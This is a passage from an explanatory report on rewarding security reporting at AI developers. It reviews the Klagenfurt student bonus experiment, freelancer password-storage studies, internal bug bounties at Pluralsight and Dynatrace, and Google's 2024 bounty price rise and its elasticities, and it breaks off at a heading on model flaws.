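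Some flaws probably do cost much more to fix late. The newsletter Computer Things (2021) reviewed the research and tentatively concluded that the most expensive defects tend to be mistakes in design, such as features that interact badly. An AI developer can replace an exposed password in minutes at any stage. If it has built its systems on the assumption that every AI agent can read the model weights, changing the design could take months. But finding flaws early also costs money, as ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out, and some coding mistakes show up only when engineers combine the parts of a system.

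The stronger argument for early reporting is that an attacker may find the flaw during the delay. In an invented example, a flaw in a server that holds model weights costs $2,000 to repair no matter when it is fixed. Each week there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker will use it to steal the weights, which would cost the company $10 million. Each week of delay adds about $50,000 in expected losses, and 20 weeks add about $950,000. Menzies and colleagues measured only the work of resolving defects, so their results do not affect this argument.

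A reward that brings in the report one day sooner would save the company about $7,000 in this example. If the flaw were in an unreleased product that no attacker could reach, the same reward would make the repair slightly cheaper at most. The company might still have to pay as much for the report, because an engineer who knows that the reward will rise at launch has a reason to wait.

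## Rewarding developers: experiments and company schemes

Few researchers have tested the effect of rewarding developers for better security. In the main experiment, student teams offered a security bonus had fewer flagged issues than other teams, but most of that gap existed before they could earn the bonus. In a study of freelance developers, asking for security made more difference than doubling the pay. Companies that reward their own staff for reporting flaws describe useful findings, but their accounts do not show what staff would have reported without a reward.

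### The Klagenfurt experiment

*Security Incentivization* studied 84 software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria in 2025. The students worked in 14 teams, each of which built a multiplayer game for Android phones. Each team wrote a front end, which runs on the player's phone, and a separate back end, which runs on a server and connects the players. The work took about four months, in three stages called sprints.

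Each student could earn 200 ordinary points and up to 20 bonus points, enough to raise the final mark by a full grade. For eight teams (52 students), the bonus depended on the results of three security scanners. For the other six teams (32 students), it depended on general code quality, as it had in earlier years. Both groups received both the security and the quality results, and their written instructions differed by a single phrase. The students did not know they were in an experiment. The comparison tests the effect of rewarding security instead of general quality, not the effect of offering a reward instead of none.

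The researchers divided the number of issues the scanners flagged by the number of lines of code, which gave an issue density. The bonus depended on how this density changed from one sprint to the next:

ΔQ = new density ÷ old density

bonus = 10 × (1 − ΔQ), rounded to a whole number, or zero if ΔQ is 1 or more

Suppose a team has 60 issues in 1,000 lines after the first sprint, a density of 0.06. After the second sprint it has 120 issues in 4,000 lines, a density of 0.03. ΔQ is 0.5, so every member of the team earns 5 points, even though the code now contains twice as many issues.

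The students never saw this formula. Instructors told them that better scan results would earn points and that removing every flagged issue would earn the full bonus. The researchers gave everyone on a team the same bonus, partly because they could not reliably trace a repair to one person. Several students might have worked on a repair that only one of them submitted.

The median density was five issues per 100 lines in the teams with the security bonus and eight in the others. A gap this large would be fairly unlikely if the groups did not really differ (p = 0.034). However, the test appears to treat all 84 scans as independent, although each team contributed six. This would make the result look more certain than it is.

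### Why the reward may not explain the gap

The difference was no longer significant once the researchers separated front ends from back ends and accounted for the sprint. This alone would not be a strong objection, because such a detailed analysis of only 14 teams could easily miss a real effect. The timing of the difference is a bigger problem. The table shows the number of issues per 100 lines implied by the researchers' statistical model.

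| Program and bonus | Sprint 1 (no bonus available) | Sprint 2 | Sprint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back end, code-quality bonus | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Back end, security bonus | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Front end, code-quality bonus | 18.5 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Front end, security bonus | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

In sprint 1, back ends in the security group already had a third fewer issues per line. By sprint 3 this gap had grown only slightly, to 38%, while the gap between front ends had shrunk from 34% to 24%. If the bonus had caused the difference, both gaps should have widened once students could earn it.

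Students knew from the start that a bonus was coming, so the reward may have made them careful early. But the bonus was for improving on sprint 1, so a team that started with very clean code had less to gain. The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers assigned whole course sections to one bonus or the other, and only one of the four instructors taught students in both groups. Teams in the security group were larger, with an average of 6.5 students compared with 5.3.

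The programming language may have mattered even more. One of the scanners, Detekt, checks the general quality of Kotlin code, and the researchers counted its findings as security issues. When they tried the scanners on four earlier student projects, Detekt flagged 69 and 67 issues in two Kotlin projects but only three in a Java project. All 14 teams in the main experiment wrote their front end in Kotlin, while only three used it for their back end. This could explain much of why front ends looked worse. If the three teams with Kotlin back ends were mostly in the code-quality group, it could also explain much of the early gap between back ends.

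Teams in the security group also wrote more code, which lowers the density if the extra lines contain few issues. By sprint 3, their front ends averaged about 503 flagged issues, compared with 365 in the other group, and had a lower density only because they contained 79% more code. Their back ends had far fewer issues, about 53 compared with nearly 200, but had started with 69% fewer. The researchers listed similar code growth in both groups as a key finding, but their own analysis found significantly faster growth in the security group.

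Another result seems to contradict the researchers' interpretation. Back ends in the security group had an average ΔQ of 4.91, compared with 2.73 for the others, and the researchers took this as a sign that the security group had put more effort into fixing issues. But by their own definition, a ΔQ above 1 means that issue density has risen. Unless they inverted the ratio when calculating these averages, density rose more in the security group's back ends. This is weak evidence against the bonus, because the difference was not significant and a few very clean programs can distort the average. A back end that goes from one issue per 1,000 lines to ten has a ΔQ of 10, although it still has few issues.

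Even a convincing drop in flagged issues would not prove the games were harder to attack. The researchers acknowledged that scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and they did not try to break into the games. They also counted critical and trivial flaws equally. Professional engineers may respond differently from students who have never studied security, and may have fewer easy mistakes to fix.

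The bonus also rewarded students for having fewer issues, not for reporting them. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be a team bonus for code that passes automated checks. Such a bonus might encourage prevention, which bounties don't reward, but it would give an engineer no reason to report a stray copy of model weights. The experiment shows that a company can measure and reward scan results with mostly free tools, but it is weak evidence that doing so improves security.

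### Asking and paying

A group of studies on password storage separated the effect of paying developers from the effect of simply asking them for security. A website should store its users' passwords scrambled, so that a thief who copies the database cannot easily read them. Most developers know that passwords are sensitive, but scrambling them takes extra work, and the website functions without it.

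Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired freelancers to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. They offered some freelancers €100 and others €200, and explicitly asked about half of them to store passwords securely. The table shows how many stored passwords securely in their first submission. It excludes one freelancer who suspected the job was part of a study.

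| | Offered €100 | Offered €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for secure storage | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 |
| Not asked | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 |

Asking freelancers for security mattered more than offering them higher pay. Of those asked, 62% provided it, compared with 19% of the others, a significant difference. Half of those offered €200 stored passwords securely, compared with 30% of those offered €100, but this difference was not significant. The study was too small to detect any but large effects, and Naiakshina and colleagues warned against dismissing pay on this evidence.

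Asking for security after submission also worked. When freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers sent a short message asking whether they could store the passwords securely. Twelve of the 18 who received such a request did so, taking a median of about three hours. One freelancer called it "a piece of cake", while another asked for an extra €20.

Pay had a clearer effect on whether freelancers accepted the work. When the job description mentioned security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted at €100 and 14 of 20 accepted at €200. They seemed to want more money for a job that included security, but those who took the job did not reliably do the extra work unless asked.

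Paying freelancers or asking them for secure storage did not give them knowledge they lacked. Of the 29 who eventually stored passwords in a form the researchers counted as secure, ten used MD5, an outdated method. Others used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and one of them insisted it was "very tough to decrypt".

Pay in this study did not depend on how securely a freelancer stored passwords, so the results show the effect of higher pay for the whole job. The study did not test a bonus for security, and its results are therefore not evidence against internal bounties. They do suggest that an AI developer should not expect generous salaries to make engineers careful about something that managers never mention.

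Earlier experiments with students had found the same pattern. In a study by Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), only two of the 20 students who were not asked for security attempted it, and neither succeeded. Of the 20 who were asked, 12 provided some protection. Many of those who failed said they would have stored passwords securely for a real company. The freelancers' work casts doubt on this, because nearly all of them believed they were working for one.

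In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 80 freelancers to find out whether AI assistants had changed the result. They divided the freelancers into four groups of 20 and paid everyone the same. The table shows the average security score of their first submissions, out of 7.

| Instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 |
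| Store passwords securely | 4.0 |
| Do both | 3.3 |

Again, asking for security produced a large and significant improvement. A request made after the first submission also helped, raising the average score from 1.3 to 5.2 among freelancers who had received no instructions at the start. Many freelancers used AI assistants without being told to, but mostly asked them for working code rather than secure code. The scores are probably out of date, because the fieldwork ended in June 2024 and current AI models are far more capable and may now protect passwords without a request. However, a model can still leave out a precaution that depends on facts nobody has given it.

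For an AI developer, the obvious lesson is to ask for precautions explicitly before paying for them. A manager can add "encrypt any copy of the weights and delete it within a day" to a task description, which costs almost nothing. But this works only for precautions the manager has already thought of. A manager can't specify a flaw that only one engineer has noticed, and a general request to report anything odd may be easier to ignore than a specific instruction. The case for rewards is stronger for such flaws, but none of these studies tested rewards for reporting them. The freelancers also worked alone for a client they had never met, whereas staff engineers have colleagues who review their code.

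### How internal bounties run

Some companies have gone further and reward staff for each valid report. Pluralsight, a training company, gave out commemorative coins, while Dynatrace paid cash, and both published accounts of their schemes. A third account, *Here's how running an internal bug bounty program can boost your company's security* (Hammond, 2022), describes a scheme that Pascal Schulz, who worked for the bounty company Intigriti, had run for a previous employer.

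| Scheme | What staff could report | Reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralsight | Any security problem, including in offices | Coins and public recognition | More than 100 coins awarded |
| Dynatrace | Flaws in the company's products | $2.50 to $1,000 | Nearly twice as many flaws as expected |
| Schulz's former employer | Flaws in the company's code | Cash and a place on a leaderboard | "Quite astounding", with no figures |

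What counts as a reportable problem matters a great deal for an AI developer. Dynatrace asked staff to look for flaws in its products. An AI developer with the same rule would pay for a flaw in its chatbot but not for a stray copy of model weights on an internal server. Pluralsight accepted reports from sales, legal and facilities staff as well as engineers. Its examples of reportable problems included open firewall rules, internal documents that anyone could read online, and people following colleagues through secure doors.

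The first report at Pluralsight arrived three days after the launch. An employee had noticed that the company was still making backups of fairly sensitive data that it no longer needed, in a system it was phasing out. The data was encrypted. The company stopped making the backups and deleted the existing ones. This is the closest real case here to the forgotten copy of model weights, and an outside researcher would probably never have found it. Other staff reported access that colleagues had kept after changing jobs, and an office door that did not quite close.

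A broad scheme also has drawbacks. Reviewers have to judge very different kinds of report, and some reports implicate colleagues more directly than reports of coding mistakes do. An employee who reports someone for holding a door open may earn a reward but damage a friendship. Pluralsight published the finder's name and team on an internal "Wall of Fame", but removed most details of the flaw. An AI developer with a similar page could let finders choose whether to be listed when their report embarrasses someone.

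Companies also need a rule about people who report their own mistakes. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for flaws in products such as the Firefox browser, excludes anyone who wrote the faulty code or otherwise helped contribute it. Pluralsight's published rules have no such ban and leave the decision to the security team. Mozilla's wording would be too broad for many teams inside an AI developer, because it could exclude almost everyone who understands the code. A narrower rule could exclude only the person who introduced the flaw.

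Dynatrace based its rewards on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale that rates how serious a flaw is from 0 to 10. It multiplied each flaw's score by an amount that rose with the severity level.

| Severity | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 to 3.9 | $2.50 to $97.50 |
| Medium | 4.0 to 6.9 | $200 to $345 |
| High | 7.0 to 8.9 | $525 to $667.50 |
| Critical | 9.0 to 10 | $900 to $1,000 |

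This gives staff much more for serious flaws, but the reward jumps at each boundary. A score of 8.9 earns $667.50 and a score of 9.0 earns $900, so staff have good reason to argue over a tenth of a point worth $232.50. At the low end, a token payment of $2.50 might backfire, so a company may do better to offer only thanks for minor flaws.

The standard scale may also suit AI developers poorly, because it rates a technical flaw in general terms, while the harm depends heavily on what the affected system holds. The same flaw is far more serious on a server with unreleased model weights than on one with marketing material. An AI developer could set a higher reward for any flaw that gives access to weights, whatever its standard score.

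### What a scheme costs to run

Rewards may cost less than the staff time needed to run a scheme. Schulz spent three months running his, mostly checking reports, and colleagues spent additional time on it. Two people assessed every finding and decided the reward. If an employee costs a company $160,000 a year, three months of that person's time costs $40,000, while 100 rewards averaging $200 cost $20,000. Dynatrace also found that checking reports and setting rewards took a lot of time that its staff could otherwise have spent testing.

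A company that saves money on reviewers may receive fewer reports later. Hammond (2022) warned in *Considerations for running an internal bug bounty program* that employees lose interest if responses and payments are slow. Several people may also report the same easy flaw in different words, and reviewers have to identify the duplicates. These problems could grow as engineers use AI agents to search for flaws, since an agent can produce many reports in the time a person takes to write one.

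The reports need protection because a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker, especially if it covers the servers that hold model weights. Dynatrace created a restricted channel for submissions and let only a few people see them. Hammond also recommended sharing reports with developers as teaching material, but only after engineers had fixed the flaws.

Dynatrace spent its whole reward budget and had to double it. It then added automated tests to catch the same flaws if they reappeared, which may be worth more than the individual repairs. Pluralsight recorded each finding in a register and tracked it until the responsible team dealt with it. The company judged that its coins had paid for themselves after the first report.

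### What the company accounts leave out

None of these accounts compares staff who were offered a reward with similar staff who were not. Pluralsight awarded more than 100 coins, but employees might have reported many of the same problems if someone had asked them to and told them where to write. The company announced the scheme in its security training, publicised findings and began praising people for reports, all at about the same time. Any of these changes could have prompted more reports than the coins did.

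The figures are also hard to interpret. Pluralsight gave free coins to its executives and board members, so its total may be higher than the number of findings. Dynatrace reported nearly twice as many flaws as it had expected but did not disclose the number. Neither company reported how many of the flaws were serious or how long they would have gone unnoticed.

Many accounts of internal bounties come from companies that sell bounty services. Both of Hammond's articles appeared on Intigriti's website and recommend its platform to solve the difficulties they describe. The practical advice may still be sound, and the estimate of three months' work does little to promote internal bounties. But a company that sells these services has little reason to publish failures. The articles also do not name Schulz's former employer, so they could describe a scheme that another account already covers.

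Despite these weaknesses, the accounts make it likely that a small reward, combined with publicity and an easy way to report, can uncover flaws that a security team did not know about. They do not show how much the reward adds. An AI developer could measure its effect by giving every team the same instructions and reporting channel but offering rewards to only half of them in the first year.

### Rewards for security champions

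Champions, the team members who help colleagues with security, need a different kind of reward. Hammond argued that companies struggle to recruit champions because candidates see no immediate benefit from the work, and suggested that bounty payments could provide one. Bounties would reward champions for finding flaws, but not for helping colleagues avoid them, which is most of the job.

Pluralsight gave the title of Security Champion to employees who had earned all four of its other coins and solved the puzzle on each. Because staff could earn only one coin a quarter, this required findings in four areas over several quarters. Three people had earned the title. It rewards persistence and skill at puzzles, but someone could earn it without ever helping a colleague, and an excellent champion who dislikes puzzles would never receive it.

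Dynatrace planned to appoint champions and give them advanced security training after its first round of rewards. This order seems sensible because a bounty can reveal which employees are good at finding flaws and enjoy it. But good finders are not always good teachers, so a company should also ask its teams which colleagues they trust.

Rass and Pinzger's proposed payment formula would suit some of this work better than a bounty. A developer who repairs code that several projects share would earn money from each project that benefits. At an AI company, an engineer who fixed the access controls used by ten internal tools would earn more than one who fixed a single tool. The formula still pays only for work that a company can measure. For advice and informal help, paid hours and credit in performance reviews are probably better, although none of these accounts tested them.

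### Evidence from AI developers

None of the three schemes belonged to a company known for training leading AI models. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, has run a bounty for outside researchers for ten years and says the bounty has become more important as agents have spread. The evidence here does not show whether Salesforce, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reward their own staff for security reports, and a company could easily run such a scheme without announcing it.

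The experiments and company accounts also did not measure whether rewards led to fewer security incidents. The Klagenfurt researchers' review of earlier work covers bounties for outsiders, legal liability and mathematical models of incentives, but it mentions no field study linking staff rewards to fewer incidents, though one may exist elsewhere. Many companies with internal bounties already record each report and repair, so they could improve the evidence without waiting for a breach. If they published the number of serious flaws that staff reported in the year before the scheme began, the later totals would be much easier to judge.

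## Bounties for outside researchers

Researchers know much more about paying outsiders to report flaws than about paying staff to do so, because companies have run bug bounties for years and some have shared their records. Higher rewards bring in more reports about the targets a company cares about most, but have little effect on the total number of reports. The best evidence comes from Google, which more than tripled its top reward in July 2024. The response came mainly from specialists who can choose which company to examine, so an AI developer should not expect the same response from its own engineers.

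### From price table to payment

A company that runs a bounty publishes a list of the flaws it will pay for and the reward for each. Google bases its rewards on what an attacker could do with the flaw and how sensitive the affected product is. The table shows the maximum rewards for three kinds of flaw before and after the increase.

| What the flaw allows | Most sensitive products: before | After | Ordinary products: before | After |
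|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code on Google's servers | $31,337 | $101,010 | $31,337 | $75,000 |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | $13,337 | $75,000 | $13,337 | $50,000 |
| Running an attacker's code in a user's browser or app | $7,500 | $20,000 | $3,133.70 | $10,000 |

Rewards for the lowest-priority products hardly changed. TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards* quoted Google's explanation that it raised rewards because its systems had become more secure, so flaws took much longer to find. Under the new rules, an exceptionally good report could earn 1.5 times the listed amount, which brought the maximum to $151,515.

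*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) divides the rest of the process into four stages: a researcher submits a report, reviewers check it, the company repairs the flaw, and the researcher gets paid. At Google, a security engineer first tries to reproduce the attack, and a report can wait a couple of weeks at this stage. If the engineer accepts the report, the product team hears about the flaw and a panel decides on the reward, usually within another three weeks. Most reports don't lead to a confirmed flaw in a product. A researcher also earns nothing for a flaw that another outsider reported first or that Google's staff had already found.

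Google runs its own bounties, while many smaller companies use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which connect them with researchers. A bounty programme can be public, meaning open to everyone, or private, meaning open only to invited researchers. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that public programmes on HackerOne attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. *Bug Bounty Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between quantity and quality. An AI developer with only one or two people to check reports would probably do better to start with a private programme.

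### The race to report first

Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, which gives anyone who finds one a reason to hurry. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, explain the incentive with an auction design that they credit to an earlier researcher, Ozment. The reward starts at *R*₀ and grows by *ε* each week, to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding flaws. After *t* weeks it is:

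*R*₀ + *ε* × *t*

Suppose the reward has reached $5,000 and grows by $100 a week. A researcher who already knows of a flaw gains $100 by waiting a week, but loses the whole reward if someone else reports it first. If the risk is 5% a week, waiting a week costs about $250 on average, so the researcher reports immediately. If the risk is 1%, waiting costs only about $50, and the researcher earns the most on average by holding the flaw back until the reward reaches $10,000, almost a year later.

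Most real bounties have fixed prices, so waiting earns nothing, and even a small risk that someone else will report the flaw first justifies reporting it immediately. An expected price rise can make waiting worthwhile. A researcher who found a top-priced flaw in June 2024 and knew what Google would pay in July would have gained by waiting unless the chance of someone else reporting it first was above 69%. A company that plans to raise its prices should therefore not disclose the increase until it takes effect.

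The race makes people report flaws soon after finding them, but it does not make them find flaws earlier in a product's life, because outsiders usually cannot examine a product until the company releases it. For an AI developer, this means outside researchers usually cannot look for flaws while a newly trained model is still only on internal servers.

Racing also wastes effort, since anyone who reports a flaw second earns nothing. According to an article published by CEPR, a network of economists, slightly more than one in three valid submissions to Bugcrowd earned money in spring 2019, but only about one in six did a year later, when the pandemic had given many people more time to look for flaws. The drop came mostly from a surge in duplicates, and the average payment for a valid submission fell by 55%. More competition gives each finder a stronger reason to hurry but makes searching less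 worthwhile. Slow repairs make this worse, as Sridhar and Ng point out, because other people can keep finding the same flaw until the company fixes it.

Maillart and colleagues also built a model of why researchers move on. In it, each flaw a person finds in a programme makes the next one less likely, because people tend to search in familiar ways. In data from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, the chance of reaching a given number of finds fell faster than the total reward rose. By their estimates, the expected payoff at a researcher's tenth find in one programme is about 35% of the payoff at the first. When finds are counted across all programmes, the expected payoff rises slightly, so researchers do better by spreading their work across programmes.

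Companies therefore benefit from bringing in new researchers. When twice as many people took part in a programme, they found about 2.1 times as many flaws. This finding may be the one that applies most directly inside an AI developer. If the same five engineers have reviewed the same servers for two years, lending them to another team for a week may reveal more flaws than paying them to review the same servers again.

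### Google's price rise

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* examined 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported to Google's main bounty and its cloud bounty between January 2023 and December 2024. It compared the 18 months before the price rise with the six months from July 2024. It excluded flaws from special grants and live hacking events to avoid mixing in other rewards. The comparison group was 367 flaws that 199 people reported to two Google programmes whose price lists stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software.

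The main programmes received an average of 35.4 flaws a month before the price rise and 48.3 afterwards, an increase of 37%. The number received by the comparison programmes grew by 11%. A simple comparison of averages suggests that the main programmes' increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but it cannot separate the effect of the price rise from a trend already under way.

The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity, which fits one line to the months before the change and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between them at the date of the change. The gap was significant for the most sensitive products (p = 0.028) but not for all flaws together (p = 0.27). This test could easily miss a gradual response, since a flaw can take months to find, and six months provided little data.

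The increase in the total is also uncertain, because it disappears when flaws in Google's cloud products are excluded. These products had accounted for about 40% of the flaws in the main programme, and they got their own bounty and a burst of publicity in October 2024. This does not prove that the price rise had no effect on the total, because a large grant in December may have drawn top researchers away from the remaining products. The increases in flaws in the most sensitive products and in exceptionally good reports remained when cloud flaws were excluded.

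Researchers reported six flaws in the most sensitive products in the 18 months before rewards rose and 20 in the six months after, an increase from 0.33 a month to 3.33. The share of flaws in ordinary products fell by about half, which implies a drop from roughly ten a month to seven, even though Google had more than doubled many of the rewards for them. Researchers seem to have responded to which products paid best, not only to whether a reward had gone up.

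### What the elasticities mean for prices

Elasticity is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. The study used the average amount Google actually paid, because the price list gives only maximums. For high-severity flaws, including critical ones, the number rose by 55% and the average payment by 230%:

55 ÷ 230 = 0.24

| Type of report | Flaws a month before | After | Elasticity |
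|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 |
| High-severity flaws | About 10 | About 16 | 0.24 |
| High-merit reports | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.34 |
| Flaws in the most sensitive products | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 |

If these figures held for smaller changes, a company that wanted 10% more reports of high-severity flaws would have to pay about 42% more for each. To get 10% more high-merit reports, which are those that reviewers marked as exceptionally good, it would have to pay about 7% more for each.

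Researchers' control over the result may explain the difference. They can decide to attack a more sensitive product or spend another day documenting a report, but they have less control over how serious a flaw turns out to be. This explanation fits earlier experiments with online workers, which the Google researchers cite, where higher bonuses helped if people believed more effort would improve the result.

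A low elasticity makes extra reports expensive, because the company also pays more for the flaws it would have received anyway. Google's average payment rose from $1,507 to $4,175. Multiplying these averages by the number of flaws reported each month shows that spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month, or roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw. For the most sensitive products, where Google had previously received almost no reports, each additional flaw cost about $17,600. That is close to the new average payment of $16,626, so Google spent little extra on reports it would have received anyway.

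An AI developer should therefore concentrate its bounty money on a few targets. Raising the reward for vulnerabilities that expose model weights is likely to achieve more than raising all rewards, provided outsiders can reach the affected systems. It may also draw researchers away from other products, as Google's increase did, and the developer's own staff would have to cover those.

The figure of 7.24 is too imprecise to use for budgeting. It rests on 26 flaws, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. The interval excludes 1, which suggests a strong response, but it is so wide that the size of the response remains unclear. The exact results also depend on choices in the analysis. An earlier version of the study gave 2.16 for high-merit reports instead of 1.34, and lower p-values for the jumps in all flaws (0.095) and in the most sensitive products (0.005).

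Average payments are also an awkward measure of price, because they rise whenever people report more valuable flaws. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the price lists had not changed. Some of the 177% rise in the main programmes may likewise be a result of better reports rather than a cause of them, which would make the elasticity of 0.21 too low. But subtracting the 11% growth in the comparison programmes would reduce the elasticity to about 0.15.

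Google's new rules may also have changed how reviewers labelled reports. Google redrew the product categories in its price list in July 2024, and once exceptional quality earned a 50% bonus, reviewers had more reason to record it. If they became more generous with the label, part of the rise in high-merit reports came from the change in labelling. All the study's researchers had ties to Google, and one of them, Krzysztof Kotowicz, had co-written the announcement of the price rise. They do report results that weaken their case, including that the increase disappears when cloud flaws are excluded.

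The labels also don't measure how much harm Google avoided. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) argues that a report's value depends partly on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts could find and fix it. Suppose one flaw could cost $5 million and has a 1% chance of being found first by an attacker, while another could cost $500,000 and has a 30% chance. Reporting the first saves $50,000 on average and reporting the second saves $150,000, although reviewers would rate the first as more severe. The Google study does not show whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws.

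### Who responded

The study separated veterans, who had submitted a report before the price rise, from newcomers. Veterans found fewer flaws in total after July 2024, but some decline is normal as people lose interest or run out of ideas. Newcomers found a larger share of all flaws than in the previous six months or the same months of 2023. But veterans were a main source of the increase in high-value flaws found. Apparently they could already find such flaws and now thought them worth the effort.

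The number of newcomers barely changed. Google attracted a few highly productive researchers, who added to both the total number of reports and the number of high-value ones. Some may have come from other companies' bounty programs. In that case, Google gained reports that its competitors lost, and security in general benefited less than Google's figures suggest.

The researchers explained this pattern by distinguishing professional bug hunters, who plan their work around what pays, from people who come across a flaw while using a product. People in the second group need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward doesn't lead them to come across more flaws.

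An engineer who notices a stray copy of model weights is much more like the person who comes across a flaw by accident. If the comparison holds, an AI developer needs to offer a reward that makes up for the trouble of reporting, but tripling it would achieve little. The researchers inferred the two groups from patterns in the data and did not ask people about their motives, so this is only a reasonable guess about employees.

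### Results into 2025

The study's appendix follows the reports to September 2025. Total reports in the main programmes kept growing, as did the number of newcomers and the number of newcomers who found at least one real flaw. But high-merit reports and flaws found in the most sensitive products tapered off later in the year. The higher rewards may have led skilled researchers to find the easier flaws, leaving only harder ones, or the best researchers may have moved on.

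The 2025 results are much weaker evidence about prices than the 2024 results because, that year, AI tools for finding flaws became popular, competitors raised their rewards, and several companies opened bounties for AI products. Google also added AI products to its abuse programme, so that programme could no longer serve as a comparison. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product reports in the other comparison programme, which covers open-source software, after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

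Google's bounty spending kept rising, from $11.8 million paid to 660 researchers in 2024 to $17.1 million paid to 747 in 2025, as heise online's *Google* reported. The average researcher earned 28% more, but these totals cover all of Google's programmes and do not show whether the extra money bought better security.

In 2012, Google added bonuses of $1,000 or more after outside reports about its browser software dropped sharply, and took the drop as a sign that flaws had become harder to find (Chromium Blog, 2012). Google (2025) gave a similar explanation for an 8% fall in submissions about Android and Google devices in 2024, when the number of critical and high-severity flaws rose by 2%. That rise makes it less likely that researchers were losing interest. A company that sees both numbers fall lacks this evidence against fading interest.

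### Earlier studies and the cost of a bounty

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the first careful comparison of bounties, covered two web browsers. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, while Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox, or roughly $1,160 and $3,000 per flaw. Google usually paid little but offered a chance of a large reward, whereas Mozilla paid a fixed amount. The chance of a large reward may have attracted more people, but the browsers also differed in design and popularity.

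Bounties accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's. They were a useful addition to other ways of finding flaws. The typical recipient had earned only one reward, which fits the later picture of a few professionals and many occasional finders.

Sridhar and Ng produced the first published estimate of how much the number of valid reports rises with the reward, using HackerOne data from 2014 to 2020 that covered more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme, which received four valid reports a month, so doubling the reward would bring in only about one more report every two months. They could not account for the severity of the flaws and thought they had probably underestimated the response. Programme managers at HackerOne told them that beginners care little about the size of the reward,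 while the best researchers care more.

Google's estimate for all flaws, 0.21, is close to this despite coming from a different company and method, so it is fairly safe to say that higher bounties do little to increase the total. HackerOne, which employed Ng, sells bounty services, and a finding that money matters less than people expect suits a company that wants customers with small budgets.

Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than other companies. Banks may be better protected. Some people who find a flaw in a bank's systems may also sell it to criminals instead of reporting it. If so, an AI developer has a similar problem, because a route to its model weights could be worth far more to a thief than any bounty.

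Maillart and colleagues found that each new programme on HackerOne reduced the number of reports to existing ones, but Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect. Sridhar and Ng's data included private programmes, and they tried to correct for companies joining when business was good.

*An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, by Walshe and Simpson, gives the fullest estimate of costs, using data collected from HackerOne and Bugcrowd in late 2018 and early 2019. The average programme on HackerOne paid about $84,000 a year ($230 a day) for 156 valid reports, or about $540 each. Hiring a software engineer in London cost roughly $65,000 in the first year, and Walshe and Simpson concluded that a bounty programme costs less than two extra engineers.

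The comparison makes bounties look like better value than they are. Sridhar and Ng noted that the $84,000 excludes platform fees, the cost of managing the programme and the time staff spend checking reports. If a company also receives 1,000 invalid reports a year and each takes an employee an hour, at $80 an hour, the annual cost almost doubles. Walshe and Simpson conceded that they had no measure of how many flaws an engineer would find or prevent.

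Their figures for serious flaws are also inconsistent. They expected 13 critical flaws a year at an average payment of $7,924 each, or about $103,000, which is more than the whole annual cost of $84,000. The severity figures came from reports that HackerOne had made public, which probably included too many expensive flaws. A company that spends $84,000 a year on its own bounty should expect fewer than 13 critical reports.

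### When the finder is an employee

An outside researcher who responds to a higher reward spends time that Google isn't paying for. Salaried engineers may take that time from their other work, so an increase that looks successful in Google's figures might not be worthwhile if a company offered it to its own employees.

The right reward for finding a flaw depends on whether the finder has inside access. Google pays up to $101,010 partly because an outsider may spend months getting into a system without seeing its code or plans. An engineer at an AI developer might notice an equally dangerous flaw while looking for a file, so it makes no sense to pay the engineer for a difficult search.

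Employees with inside access also face little competition to report a flaw first, because often only one engineer knows about it. When several colleagues know, paying only the first to report it could lead them to hide their suspicions from one another.

Outside researchers can choose not to report a serious flaw, but employees usually have a duty to report it. A company can require its staff to report flaws without extra pay, but it can't easily enforce this because nobody else knows what an engineer has noticed. A large reward for employees may even weaken their duty by suggesting that reporting is optional.

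Finally, staff can plant flaws and then report them, and a reward of $101,010 would make that far more tempting than Pluralsight's $5 coin did. An AI developer that wants to pay such sums should offer them only to people who cannot change its code.

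## Rewards for flaws in AI products and models

AI companies run their own bounties, and some now pay for flaws in how a model behaves as well as flaws in code. Companies usually reward a researcher who gains access to another customer's data, but not one who gets a model to break its rules. They often publish what they pay and how many people take part, but seldom report whether the payments made their products safer.

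### Why model flaws fit a bounty badly

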